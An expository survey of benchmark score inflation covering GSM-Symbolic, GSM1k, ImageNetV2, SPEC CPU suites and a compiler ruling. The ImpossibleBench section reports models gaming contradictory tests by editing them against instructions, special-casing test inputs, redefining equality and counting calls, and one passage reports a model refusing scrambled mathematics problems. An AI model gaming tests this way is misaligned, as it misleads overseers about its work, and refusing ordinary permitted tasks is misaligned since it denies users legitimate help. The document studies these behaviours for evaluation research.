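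In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates. One original question describes 62 toys, made up of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, and asks how many bouncy balls there are. The template keeps the wording and the solution steps but varies the names and numbers. The researchers generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 sets of 100, and tested 25 models on them. In another experiment, they added a detail that didn't affect the answer.

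The table shows five of the models. The spread is the standard deviation of a model's scores across the 50 sets.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers (average) | Spread | With an irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 3.0 | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 3.4 | 22.4% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 2.9 | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 1.9 | 63.1% |
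| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 1.8 | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had been in the models' training data, and concluded that the models matched patterns instead of reasoning formally. Llama3-8b-instruct and o1-mini did slightly better on the new versions, and GPT-4o hardly changed, although the researchers wrote that all the models did worse.

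### Chance and harder sums

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that much of this should be expected from tests of 100 questions. If Phi-3.5-mini had an 82.1% chance of answering each question correctly, chance alone would make its scores vary between sets with a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. The actual standard deviation was 3.4 points. The variation between sets that Mirzadeh and colleagues had found striking was therefore not evidence of fragility.

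The drop from the original questions is harder to dismiss as chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that it is not statistically significant under the test that Ivanova and colleagues prefer, which treats the original and renumbered questions as separate samples. But the samples are not separate, because each renumbered question is matched to an original. It is fairer to treat the original 100 questions as a fifty-first set. If the original numbers were nothing special, a model's score on that set should usually lie within two standard deviations of its average for the other 50. GPT-4o's score was well within that range, and Phi-3.5-mini's was 1.7 standard deviations above its average. Gemma2-9b-it's score was 2.6 standard deviations above, and that of an older model, Phi-2, was 3.3 above, differences that chance alone explains poorly.

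Ivanova and colleagues' other, stronger objection is that the new questions may simply have been harder, because models make more mistakes with longer numbers. In the toy template, the total ranged from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200, so the template could not have generated the original question, where they were 62 and 14. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often Phi-3.5-mini added numbers correctly, and estimated that it would get all three sums in this question right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges close to the original. That 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9-point drop in the table. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points. These estimates come from one template, and the other 99 may have had more suitable ranges.

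To see whether the new numbers had made the arithmetic harder, Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers. On the original questions, 98.9% of the equations were correct, against 98.3% on the renumbered ones. They considered this difference too small to matter, but the errors accumulate. If a solution contains four equations, the chance that all of them are correct falls from about 95.7% to 93.4%. Harder arithmetic would therefore account for a little over 2 points of Gemma's 7.9-point drop.

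A better experiment would choose number ranges that include the original values and keep the same number of digits. It could also let the model use a calculator, so that addition errors would not count as failures to understand the question. The most convincing control is a model that cannot have seen the original questions, such as one whose training ended before they were published. If that model's score drops as much on the altered copies as newer models' scores do, the altered copies are harder.

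People make these mistakes too. A pupil who can solve the toy problem with small numbers will sometimes forget to carry a digit with larger ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that the scores of a grade-school student with real understanding would not vary as much as the models' did when only the names changed, but they tested no students. Giving both versions to people under the same conditions would show how large a drop is normal for them.

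Generating more versions of each question reduces the noise less than it seems to. If a model misunderstands a template, it will probably get most of the 50 versions wrong, so they are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. With m versions of each question and a correlation of ρ between versions, a total of N questions carries about as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 5,000 questions with m = 50 and ρ = 0.5, that is only about 196. An evaluator who wants more precision needs more templates.

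Comparing each original question with its altered copy can also make a drop in scores easier to detect, without collecting more data. Suppose a model answers 176 of 200 original questions correctly and 164 of the altered copies. If the evaluator treats these as two separate samples, the difference is about 1.7 standard errors, which is not quite convincing. But if the model answered 20 questions correctly only in their original form and 8 only in their altered form, the evaluator can compare those two numbers directly. The difference is then 12/√28, or about 2.3 standard errors.

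Wrong answers can also be evidence of memorization. If the toys now add up to 75 and the model still says there are 14 bouncy balls, it has probably memorized the original answer, whereas an answer of 26 instead of 27 is more likely to be a slip. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes a related design that keeps a problem's situation but asks for a different unknown. It also cites evidence that memorization and real reasoning can coexist in one model, so a model that has memorized an answer might have been able to work it out anyway.

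### Details that might matter

The irrelevant details caused the largest drops in scores in Mirzadeh and colleagues' experiment. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this experiment with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where Mirzadeh worked, had not released the questions with irrelevant details, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new ones. It then used GPT-5.5, a different company's model, to check whether each detail was irrelevant, and only 117 of the 945 questions passed. One rejected detail was that an item had cost a different amount last month, which might leave a reader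 unsure which price to use. On the full set, accuracy fell much as it had in the original experiment. On the 117 accepted questions, it fell by 0 to 2 points, which could easily have been chance.

At an accuracy of about 95%, a sample of only 117 could miss a real drop of about 4 points, but not one of 32 points, which is what GPT-4o lost in 2024. A second model used as judge accepted 36% of the details, compared with 12% for the first, and the two judges agreed only weakly, but the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either.

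Ambiguity probably explains most of the drop in the replication. It explains the kiwi example less well, since few people would subtract the small kiwis. The accepted details may also have been unusually easy to ignore. One was a discount for buying at least 50 of an item when the customer was buying fewer. Human judges who hadn't seen the models' answers could partly settle this by marking the details they would have used.

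### Competition problems in disguise

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, criticised changing the numbers in a problem because a wrong answer doesn't show whether the reasoning or the arithmetic failed. They kept the mathematics the same and changed the text of problems from AIME, a demanding American competition for school students. Their 13 changes included reversing the order of the words, alternating the words of two problems, and writing the text up and down the columns of a grid. A computer program could reverse each change exactly, and the model received instructions for undoing all but the simplest.

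GPT-5.4 lost only 3% of its accuracy on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Two smaller models with published weights, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate the model. A reader who saw only the averages would conclude that Claude was about as bad at disguised mathematics as Nemotron-7B.

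The refusals are a problem for anyone who wants to use the model on strange text, but they provide very little evidence about its mathematical ability. It is also hard to tell why the smaller models failed, because scrambling individual letters breaks up the usual tokens and makes the models process text in an unfamiliar form. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from the decoding or from its effect on the reasoning that followed.

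Golikov and colleagues tried to remove this complication with a separate experiment, in which models solved several ordinary problems in one session and only the last one counted. The models with published weights became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew. This is evidence of a real weakness, but a different one from relying on familiar wording. An evaluator could measure decoding directly by asking for the recovered text first, then scoring only the problems that the model had recovered correctly. To find out whether familiarity had inflated the original scores, the evaluator could also disguise some unpublished problems in the same way. If accuracy drops just as much on those problems, the disguise is the cause of the drop.

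The strongest models did much better here than readers might expect from the 2024 experiment. Of the early 2026 models, GPT-5.4 nearly always handled disguised competition problems, and Claude Opus 4.6 ignored clearly irrelevant details in school mathematics. Developers have released more capable models since then.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

Altered tests can also show whether a model is doing the task or only satisfying the grader. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests that check programming solutions so that they contradict the written instructions. If the instructions call for a function that turns 2 into 4, for example, the altered test might expect 5. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. A correct solution fails the altered tests, so a low score is good, and every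 pass shows that the model satisfied the test by going against its instructions.

ImpossibleBench contains impossible versions of tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, and LiveCodeBench, which uses shorter programming puzzles. The "one-off" version changes one expected result. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that contradicts it, so no ordinary program can pass both.

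GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. To pass, some models edited the tests, although the instructions prohibited it. Some wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected value, much like the compilers that recognised eqntott. Others redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded, or wrote functions that counted how often the test called them and changed the answer on the second call.

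If an altered test still accepts a correct solution, an honest model could pass it and appear to have cheated. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran every altered test against the original correct solution and against a version of the code with no changes. Both should fail, so they dropped any test that either one passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off tests and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They could not run this check on LiveCodeBench because they had no standard solutions for it.

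A model might also follow a test in good faith, taking it to be more up to date than the instructions. The large effect of prompt wording suggests that this sometimes happens. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% with the strictest one, which included an instruction to stop if a test was wrong. On the original LiveCodeBench tasks, the prompt made no statistically significant difference to scores, so an evaluator who looked only at those would have missed the change in behaviour.

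Good faith is a less plausible explanation for the SWE-bench results, because the prompt was already strict. But when the researchers added a way to report a faulty task and end the session, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. At least for the two OpenAI models, much of the behaviour seems to have depended on having to keep submitting answers after each failure.

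Models have less reason to exploit a test when they can solve the problem, so a 54% pass rate on impossible tasks does not mean that 54% of a model's ordinary passes are false. If a model solves a fraction p of ordinary tasks honestly and exploits the tests on a fraction c of the rest, its score is p + (1 − p)c. If p is 60% and c is 50%, the score is 80%, of which 20 points are inflation. As p rises, the inflation shrinks even if c stays the same.

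The calculation also assumes that the model can see the tests. Zhong and colleagues gave models full access to them, but the original benchmarks do not. When they hid the tests, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell to nearly zero, though the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored the ordinary scores and prevented editing, but models could still write code that recognised the tests.

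The rates in this study are out of date because developers have since replaced the models it tested, all of which are from 2025 or earlier. Anyone can still use the method by making new impossible tasks from a current benchmark. They would need to give every model the same prompt, number of attempts and access to the tests, because each of these changed the results.

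## New tests and new versions of old tests

An altered version of an old test keeps most of the original. When researchers put new numbers into GSM8K questions, for example, a model that had memorized the solution steps could still use them. A fresh test consists of new items that follow the old test's specification and that the tested systems cannot have seen. If scores drop on the fresh test, the old scores may have been inflated, but the new items may also be harder.

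SPEC has replaced its processor suite six times since 1989, and each time some machines were scored on both the old and new suites. Each replacement is a natural experiment, but an imperfect one, because SPEC also changes what it measures to keep up with users' programs. AI researchers have sometimes tried to change only the test items and keep the content the same.

### From SPEC89 to SPEC92

SPEC's second suite came out in January 1992. It kept five of the six floating-point programs from 1989, left out matrix300, which cache blocking had made nine times faster, and added nine others. Both suites scored machines relative to the same VAX 11/780 minicomputer, but floating-point scores fell sharply on the new one. Slater (1992) reported that the score of IBM's top system fell 42%, from 160.9 on SPECfp89 to 93.6 on SPECfp92. In Case's comparison a few months later, the score fell 40% for IBM's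 POWERstation 560 but only 17% for Sun's SPARCstation 2.

The POWERstation's floating-point score fell by about 28% relative to the SPARCstation's (0.60 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.72). If the new programs had simply lowered scores on every machine, IBM and Sun would have lost the same percentage. Slater noted that Sun had never managed as big a boost on matrix300 as other vendors. It therefore had less to lose when the suite changed.

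Dropping matrix300 probably doesn't explain all of IBM's loss, though. Slater doesn't give the top system's ratio on that program, but the Powerstation 550 had reached about 730. If the top system had the same ratio, its other five programs would have averaged about 119. On a logarithmic scale, the fall from 160.9 to 119 is a little over half of the total drop. With a ratio of 1,000, the share would be about two-thirds, and the ratio would have to be about 2,400 to explain the whole drop.

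The rest presumably came from the changed content, which can move a score in either direction without any tuning. Intel's integer score rose under the new suite. Intel said it used the same compiler as before, and that the two new integer programs happened to suit that compiler and the x86 design. Hewlett-Packard's HP 9000 lost 11% on the integer programs, the largest such drop in Case's comparison.

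Vendors kept quoting SPEC89 scores after SPEC92 replaced it. IBM's press releases highlighted its top system's score of 100.3 on all ten of the 1989 programs, although the system's integer score was below 50. Sun, by contrast, quoted only SPEC92 figures for its new SPARCstation 10. Slater called this laudable but noted that the new suite also made Sun look better against its competitors. In September, Case found that SPEC89 figures were still very popular with vendors because they were usually higher. A buyer who compared one company's SPEC89 score with another's SPEC92 score would have been worse off than if SPEC had never replaced the suite.

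### SPEC95 and main memory

The next replacement, in 1995, changed the content much more visibly. Its programs used larger sets of data, so processors had to fetch more from main memory. In *First SPEC95 Results Pump Up HP, IBM*, Gwennap compared ten processors under SPEC92 and SPEC95. SPEC95 scores were much smaller numbers, so Gwennap multiplied each SPEC92 score by 0.0247, the average ratio between the two. Seven of the ten SPEC95 integer scores were within 10% of the scaled SPEC92 scores, but only three of the nine floating-point scores were.

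| Processor | Speed of path to main memory | Change in integer score | Change in floating-point score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Power2 | 2,300 MB/s | +3% | +47% |
| HP PA-7200 | 768 MB/s | +5% | +13% |
| Intel Pentium | 528 MB/s, shared with cache | −5% | −17% |
| HP PA-7150 | 264 MB/s | +9% | −8% |
| Sun SuperSparc-2 | 264 MB/s | −21% | −29% |

Both HP chips came from the same company and ran at similar clock rates, 120 and 125 MHz, so differences in tuning are unlikely to explain why one gained 13% in floating point and the other lost 8%. The PA-7200 could read main memory almost three times as fast as the other chip. Sun's loss may also have little to do with inflation. The SuperSparc-2 had a slow path to memory and a fast path to its cache, and the SPEC92 programs mostly fitted in the cache. For users with large data sets, the old score had been too high because of drift.

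Sun had also changed compilers. Its SPEC92 scores came from compilers made by another company, Apogee, which were more advanced than the Sun compiler it used for its first SPEC95 scores. Gwennap also compared SPEC95 results obtained with restricted compiler settings to SPEC92 results obtained with full tuning. This mattered most for the Pentium, whose floating-point score rose by 28% when Intel tuned the settings for each program. With that tuning, its 17% loss would become a gain of about 6% (0.83 × 1.28 ≈ 1.06).

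The scaling factor also hides any inflation shared by all vendors. Because it is an average of the ratios between new and old scores, it makes the typical change close to zero. If every vendor's SPEC92 score had been 30% too high, the factor would have hidden the full 30%. The agreement between the integer scores is therefore good evidence that no vendor, except possibly Sun and Digital, had gained much more than the others, but it is not evidence that SPEC92 scores were accurate.

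The order of the processors changed less than their scores. Dividing each new score by its change recovers the old order, and the rank correlation between old and new is about 0.88 for the integer programs and 0.93 for the floating-point programs. The floating-point order was more stable, even though those scores moved much more, because they were widely spread, with the fastest chip more than five times as fast as the slowest. Seven of the ten integer scores lay between 3.6 and 4.5, so small changes moved the Pentium from fifth place to eighth.

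### SPEC CPU 2026

SPEC (2026) released its current suites on May 5, nine years after the previous ones. They contain 52 benchmarks, up from 43. The benchmarks are based on 38 applications, which a committee chose from more than 70 candidates. Many applications appear in two tests, one measuring how quickly a machine finishes a single task and the other how much work it can do with many copies running.

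*SPEC CPU* (Madhav, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the committee tried to make the benchmarks harder to tune for. More of the programs now run several inputs, so that a trick that works on one input may fail on the others. The committee avoided programs that spend most of their time in a few functions, and it chose more programs so that a speedup on one would affect the total less.

These aims can conflict with realism. The committee considered llama.cpp, a widely used program that runs language models on ordinary processors. Its developers had written some of the code for particular processors, and SPEC had to remove that code so that the program would run on any machine. After that, the program spent 95% of its running time in one inefficient loop. The committee left it out because it no longer behaved as it does for real users and would have been an easy target for narrow optimization.

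Some companies also had early access to the programs in CPU 2026. The committee's members work for companies such as Intel, AMD, IBM and Nvidia, and for years before the release they ran the candidate programs on their own processors, using their own compilers among others. Madhav and colleagues say the committee scrutinized candidates that seemed already tuned for a member's processors and often excluded them. Still, well before outsiders saw the final list, a member company could have begun tuning its compiler for a program likely to be on it.

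Some programs from CPU 2017 remain, but SPEC gave them new inputs, newer source code or both. SPEC had published more than 51,000 results for the old suites by April 2026, but it provides no formula for converting them into new scores and says that the correlation between old and new scores is "far from perfect". A machine's new score will normally be lower simply because the new reference machine is faster.

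SPEC phased out the old suites over about six months. Until August 10, companies could submit results for either version. From then until November 2, SPEC published a CPU 2017 result only if the company also submitted a CPU 2026 result for the same configuration. SPEC did this to collect new results quickly. Researchers can also use the paired results to compare the two versions, although the compilers and settings could differ within a pair. SPEC retired CPU 2017 on November 17. Companies can still publish results for it elsewhere if they plainly disclose that it has been retired.

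### Comparisons of CPU 2017 and CPU 2026

So far, the new suites have not changed the rankings much. ServeTheHome's *SPEC Consortium Releases SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suite* tested one system each from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. With a single copy of the benchmark running, their new integer scores were 55% to 58% of their old ones. Intel's new floating-point score was 54% of its old one and Nvidia's was 46%, so Nvidia's fell about 15% relative to Intel's. Nvidia still had the best single-copy performance overall under the new suite. With many copies running, the three systems' scores fell by similar amounts.

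Three systems are too few to say much about rankings in general. ServeTheHome also compiled the programs with a free compiler at modest settings. That is a sensible way to compare chips, but it leaves out the vendors' own compilers, where benchmark tuning has usually happened.

Li, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *SPEC CPU2026*, ran the old and new versions of the benchmark on nine server platforms. The typical new program uses almost twice as much memory as the typical old one. The new integer programs also miss the instruction cache about twice as often and cause less than half as many wrong branch predictions. In 1992, a Hewlett-Packard analysis found that SPEC's programs put little pressure on the instruction cache. A chip designed for large programs should now do better than before, and one with excellent branch prediction should lose some of its advantage, even without any tuning.

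Li and colleagues found that an Intel server chip from 2023 was 13% faster than one from 2021 on the old integer programs, but only 7% faster on the new ones. They used the same free compiler, GCC, throughout, so special rules in Intel's compiler can't explain the difference. The result is still hard to interpret, because Intel's engineers may have designed the newer chip with the old programs in mind, or the new programs may depend more on parts of the chip that improved less.

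A comparison of compilers gives a stronger hint that developers had used up the easy gains on CPU 2017. Moving from GCC 13 to GCC 15 sped up the old integer programs by 4% and the new ones by 8%. In floating point, the old programs slowed by 1% and the new ones sped up by 5%. Li and colleagues suggest that compilers had evolved alongside the old suite for a decade, leaving little room for further gains on it.

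The integer result may depend heavily on one program, the chess engine 706.stockfish. GCC 15 cut its instruction count by up to two-thirds. If the program's running time fell by as much, it alone would have raised the average score of the 14 integer programs by about 8% (3^(1/14) ≈ 1.08). But the floating-point programs show the same pattern, and stockfish is not among them.

### New photographs for ImageNet

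An AI researcher who wants to detect inflated scores can try to change the test items and keep everything else the same. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny labelled images. Researchers had competed on both for almost ten years. A model scores a point if its first guess matches the label.

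For ImageNet, the researchers went back to Flickr, the photo-sharing site that the original creators had used. They matched the original search terms and collected pictures uploaded at around the same time as the originals, because cars and phones had changed since then. Workers hired online then selected the pictures that fitted each label, following the original instructions. The new test, ImageNetV2, had 10,000 images. The researchers built a new test of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 in a similar way.

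Every model did worse, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. When any of a model's five best guesses could count as correct, the best model's ImageNet accuracy fell by about as much as the field had gained in five years. But the order of the models hardly changed, as these ImageNet results show.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
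|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The changes at the top are too small to be meaningful, since a score on 10,000 images is accurate to within about one percentage point.

Recht and colleagues divided each drop into three parts. Let S_old and S_new be a model's scores on the two tests, and let A_old and A_new be the accuracy it would have on an unlimited supply of pictures of each kind. Then

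S_old − S_new = (S_old − A_old) + (A_old − A_new) + (A_new − S_new).

S_old − A_old is positive if researchers have tuned the model to the particular pictures in the old test. A_old − A_new is the difference in difficulty between the two kinds of picture. A_new − S_new is due to chance and is far too small here to explain a drop of 11 points.

Comparing many models can help separate how much of the drop in scores came from tuning to the old test and how much from the new test being harder. Researchers had been choosing designs by their scores on the same test for years, so later models should have been more closely tuned to it and, if tuning had caused the drops, should have lost more. Instead, they lost slightly less. Each extra point on the original test came with an average of 1.11 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.69 for CIFAR-10.

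That last finding depends partly on how one measures a drop, because a model near 100% has fewer points to lose. In log-odds, the measure suggested earlier for comparing residuals, PNASNet lost 0.62 and AlexNet 0.50, so the better model lost slightly more. On CIFAR-10, the best model also lost slightly more than the worst. This weakens the claim that later models generalize better, but the ImageNet drops are still similar enough that a difference in difficulty is the simplest explanation for most of them.

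The researchers could also reproduce the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest pictures from their new collection. So a careful team following the original procedure had unintentionally made a test about 11 points harder. Anyone who tested only one model on the new pictures would probably have concluded that its old score was badly inflated.

### New school mathematics problems

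Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, took more care to match the difficulty of the old test. The team, at the data company Scale AI, paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without using language models.

The main steps were:

1. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that needed a certain number of steps and wrote a new problem that needed the same number. The researchers requested short and long problems in the same proportions as in GSM8K.
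2. A reviewer checked each problem, and other people then solved it without seeing the intended answer. If their answers differed from it, the researchers discarded the problem. This left 1,419 of the original 2,108.
3. A further quality check left 1,375.
4. Language models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the researchers removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

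The last step deals with the weakness that Ivanova and colleagues found in the renumbered GSM8K questions.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how closely the new problems matched the old ones. They showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one, and asked which was the odd one out. People chose correctly in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, which is consistent with the 20% expected from guessing. In another test, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones. This suggests the new problems were no harder, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance, and the results don't rule out that the new problems took people about 10% longer.

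Models whose training data is older than GSM8K are a more direct check, because they can't have learned its answers. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B did about equally well on both sets. But both models are weak at mathematics, and a model that solves very few problems in either set can't show much difference between them.

The results varied much more from model to model than those for ImageNet. The worst models lost about 8 percentage points on the new problems, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, lost little or nothing. Several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard scored substantially lower.

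Chance could explain a drop of 2 or 3 points between two tests, but it is a poor explanation for a drop of 8 points or for drops across a whole family of models. If each test has about 1,200 problems and a model solves three-quarters of them, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how readily each model would reproduce the text of GSM8K problems. Models that did so more readily tended to have larger drops in score, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This points to memorization but leaves much of the variation unexplained. Mistral Large did equally well on both sets, unlike the smaller Mistral models. The researchers doubted that Mistral had kept GSM8K out of the training data of only its largest model, and thought it more likely that a sufficiently capable model can solve new problems even if it has seen the old ones.

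Even the models with large drops could solve many new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but it still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so their gaps shouldn't be applied to current models. Repeating the experiment with GSM1k would also reveal little now, because the best models could already solve nearly all such problems by June 2024, and having seen GSM8K could add little to their scores.

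### Separating difficulty from inflation

An evaluator could use the same method for a harder test, with a better control. Here is an invented example with two editions of a test and three models.

| Model | Old edition | New edition | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, trained before either edition came out | 50% | 46% | 4 |
| Developer X, trained between the two | 70% | 66% | 4 |
| Developer Y, trained between the two | 74% | 63% | 11 |

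The control can't have been trained on either edition, so its drop suggests that the new one is about 4 points harder. Developer X's model dropped by the same amount as the control, so its old score shows no sign of inflation. Developer Y's model dropped 7 points more than the control, probably because of contamination or tuning. The larger drop put it behind X's model, which it had beaten on the old edition.

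A control should be as capable as possible, since the two editions may differ in difficulty for a strong model but not for a weak one. Suitable controls become harder to find as models improve, because the strongest models are usually the newest and the most likely to have seen the old edition.

A new test also can't detect every kind of tuning. If a developer trains a model on a million invented problems in the style of GSM8K, the model may do equally well on GSM8K and GSM1k because it really has become better at that style of problem. Its score may still be inflated as a measure of general mathematical reasoning.

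### Renewed tests and private tests

A new test stays fresh only until developers train on it. Evaluators can keep replacing it, or they can keep it secret.

AIME, the American school mathematics competition, has new problems every year, so an evaluator can test a model on problems written after the model's training ended. Zhang and colleagues describe another approach, in which a program generates a new version of each problem for every evaluation and never reuses it. This takes little effort, but they point out that the versions differ only slightly in their numbers and so cover only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

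Renewing a test makes it harder to follow progress over time. If last year's best model scored 62% on last year's problems and this year's scores 66% on this year's, the model could be better or the problems could be easier. To find out, the evaluator has to run the old model on the new problems too, which may be impossible if its developer has withdrawn it. This is easier with processors, since an old workstation will still run a new program if it has enough memory and a suitable compiler.

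The content of new test items also has to be new. A programming task from a public software project may have been online, with its solution, long before an evaluator added it to a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified. In that case, comparing the benchmark's publication date with the end of a model's training doesn't show whether the task was new to the model.

A private test doesn't need frequent rewriting, but outsiders can't check it. Readers of a public benchmark can look for ambiguous questions and wrong answers. For example, someone found the faulty grader behind Opus 4.5's first CORE-Bench score by examining how it marked particular answers. Apple didn't release the questions to which it had added irrelevant details, so outsiders still don't know how many were ambiguous. With a private test, readers have to trust the evaluator to choose fair questions, mark answers correctly and give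 no developer special access.

Zhang and colleagues tried to limit this drawback. They published 50 of their problems, promised to publish their evaluation code, and committed to releasing the whole set by June 2025, or sooner if three open models with different origins reached 95%. By then, they reasoned, the problems would be too easy to be useful. Outsiders can eventually check the evaluator's work under a promise like this, but only after the results have influenced people's choices.

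Private test questions can also leak. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the evaluator has to send the questions to those computers. Zhang and colleagues believed that developers don't usually train on such material, but kept back a few additional problems in case some did. If a later model did much better on the problems they had sent than on the ones they had kept, that would suggest a leak. Because they kept only a few, the check would detect only a large difference.

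Recht and colleagues mention a design that would have made their experiment much easier to interpret. The creators of a benchmark could collect twice as many items as they need, divide them at random, publish one half and hide the other for several years. The two halves would then differ in difficulty only by chance. If scores dropped on the hidden half by more than chance would explain, that would be evidence of inflation, and nobody would have to match steps, answer sizes or upload dates afterwards. Recht and colleagues knew of no such hidden half for ImageNet or CIFAR-10.

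SPEC can't keep its tests private in this way, because vendors run the programs themselves and need the source code to compile them.

### Whether rankings survive

ImageNetV2 supports the optimistic view that benchmark scores exaggerate how good systems are but still rank them correctly. Someone choosing an image classifier by its original score would have made nearly the same choice with the new pictures. SPEC95 also mostly kept the order of the processors, although some of their scores changed a lot.

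The results from GSM1k and SPEC92 are less encouraging. Some companies had gained much more from the old tests than others, so their lead shrank or disappeared on the new ones. On this view, the ImageNet ranking survived because everyone had tuned in similar ways, and we shouldn't expect the same when developers differ in how hard they tune or how carefully they remove test questions from their training data.

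Both views can be right, depending on how far apart the systems are. Suppose inflation varies between developers with a standard deviation of 3 points, independently of how good their models are. The benchmark will then put two models in the wrong order about 1% of the time if their true scores differ by 10 points, and about 32% of the time if they differ by 2. The models that Recht and colleagues tested scored from about 24% to 72% on the new ImageNet pictures, and most of their drops were within a point or two of one another, so a large change in the order would have been surprising.

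Buyers usually compare a few recent models with similar scores. Uneven tuning is most likely to change the order of such models. Buyers should also expect the most inflated scores at the top of a leaderboard, since a model can get there through ability, tuning or both. A high rank correlation across a hundred old and new models is therefore weak evidence that the top five are in the right order.

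A test of new problems must be large to check the ranking of models with similar scores. If two models each solve about 80% of the problems, and the evaluator treats their results as independent, a difference of 2 points reaches two standard errors only with about 3,200 problems. Comparing the models problem by problem would reduce that number. Zhang and colleagues had to collect 2,108 problems to get the 1,205 in GSM1k. At the same rejection rate, a test of 3,200 would require writing about 5,600.

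## Inspection of compilers, training data, transcripts and answer keys

Testing on new problems can show that an old score was too high, but not why. Examining how the score was produced may reveal the cause. In 1996, for example, Motorola's engineers read the compiled eqntott program and found the error that SPEC's check of the answers had missed. AI evaluators can examine other evidence, including a model's training data, the transcript of its work on a task, and the answer key.

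Inspection can reveal things that scores can't, such as whether a compiler applies a technique widely or only to a benchmark. It is less useful for estimating inflation, because finding a benchmark-specific technique doesn't show how many points it added. Finding nothing also doesn't rule out a problem, since the inspector may have looked in the wrong place.

### The xalancbmk ruling

523.xalancbmk, one of ten integer programs in SPEC's 2017 suite, converts structured documents into web pages and other formats. In February 2024, SPEC attached a note to many published results for machines with Intel processors. It had ruled that the compiler used for those results relied on "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up this program, in a way that would help few other programs. SPEC said it would publish no more results that used the optimization but kept the old ones in its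 database for historical reference.

Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reported more than 2,600 marked results, mostly for servers with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon chips, known as Sapphire Rapids. Citing the news site Phoronix, it said the affected versions of Intel's compiler were 2022.0 to 2023.0. The marked results include one that SPEC (2023) published in March for a machine tested with version 2022.1.

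TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* reports Phoronix's estimate that the optimization could raise the overall integer score by 9% when a machine ran one copy of each program, and by about 4% when it ran many. If only xalancbmk gained, it must have run about 2.4 times as fast in the first case (1.09¹⁰) and 1.5 times as fast in the second (1.04¹⁰).

A reader looking for outliers would probably not have noticed the speedup in xalancbmk. In June 2023, SPEC (2023) published a result for an xFusion server that now carries the note. In that result, xalancbmk has a ratio of 604, behind three other programs with ratios of 633 to 801. Without a 1.5-fold speedup, its ratio would have been about 408, still the fourth highest.

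The published compiler settings did not help either. The xFusion result lists them all, and the optimization settings are the same for all four C++ programs in the suite. Base results like this one must use common settings, but that requirement does not stop a rule inside the compiler from applying to only one program.

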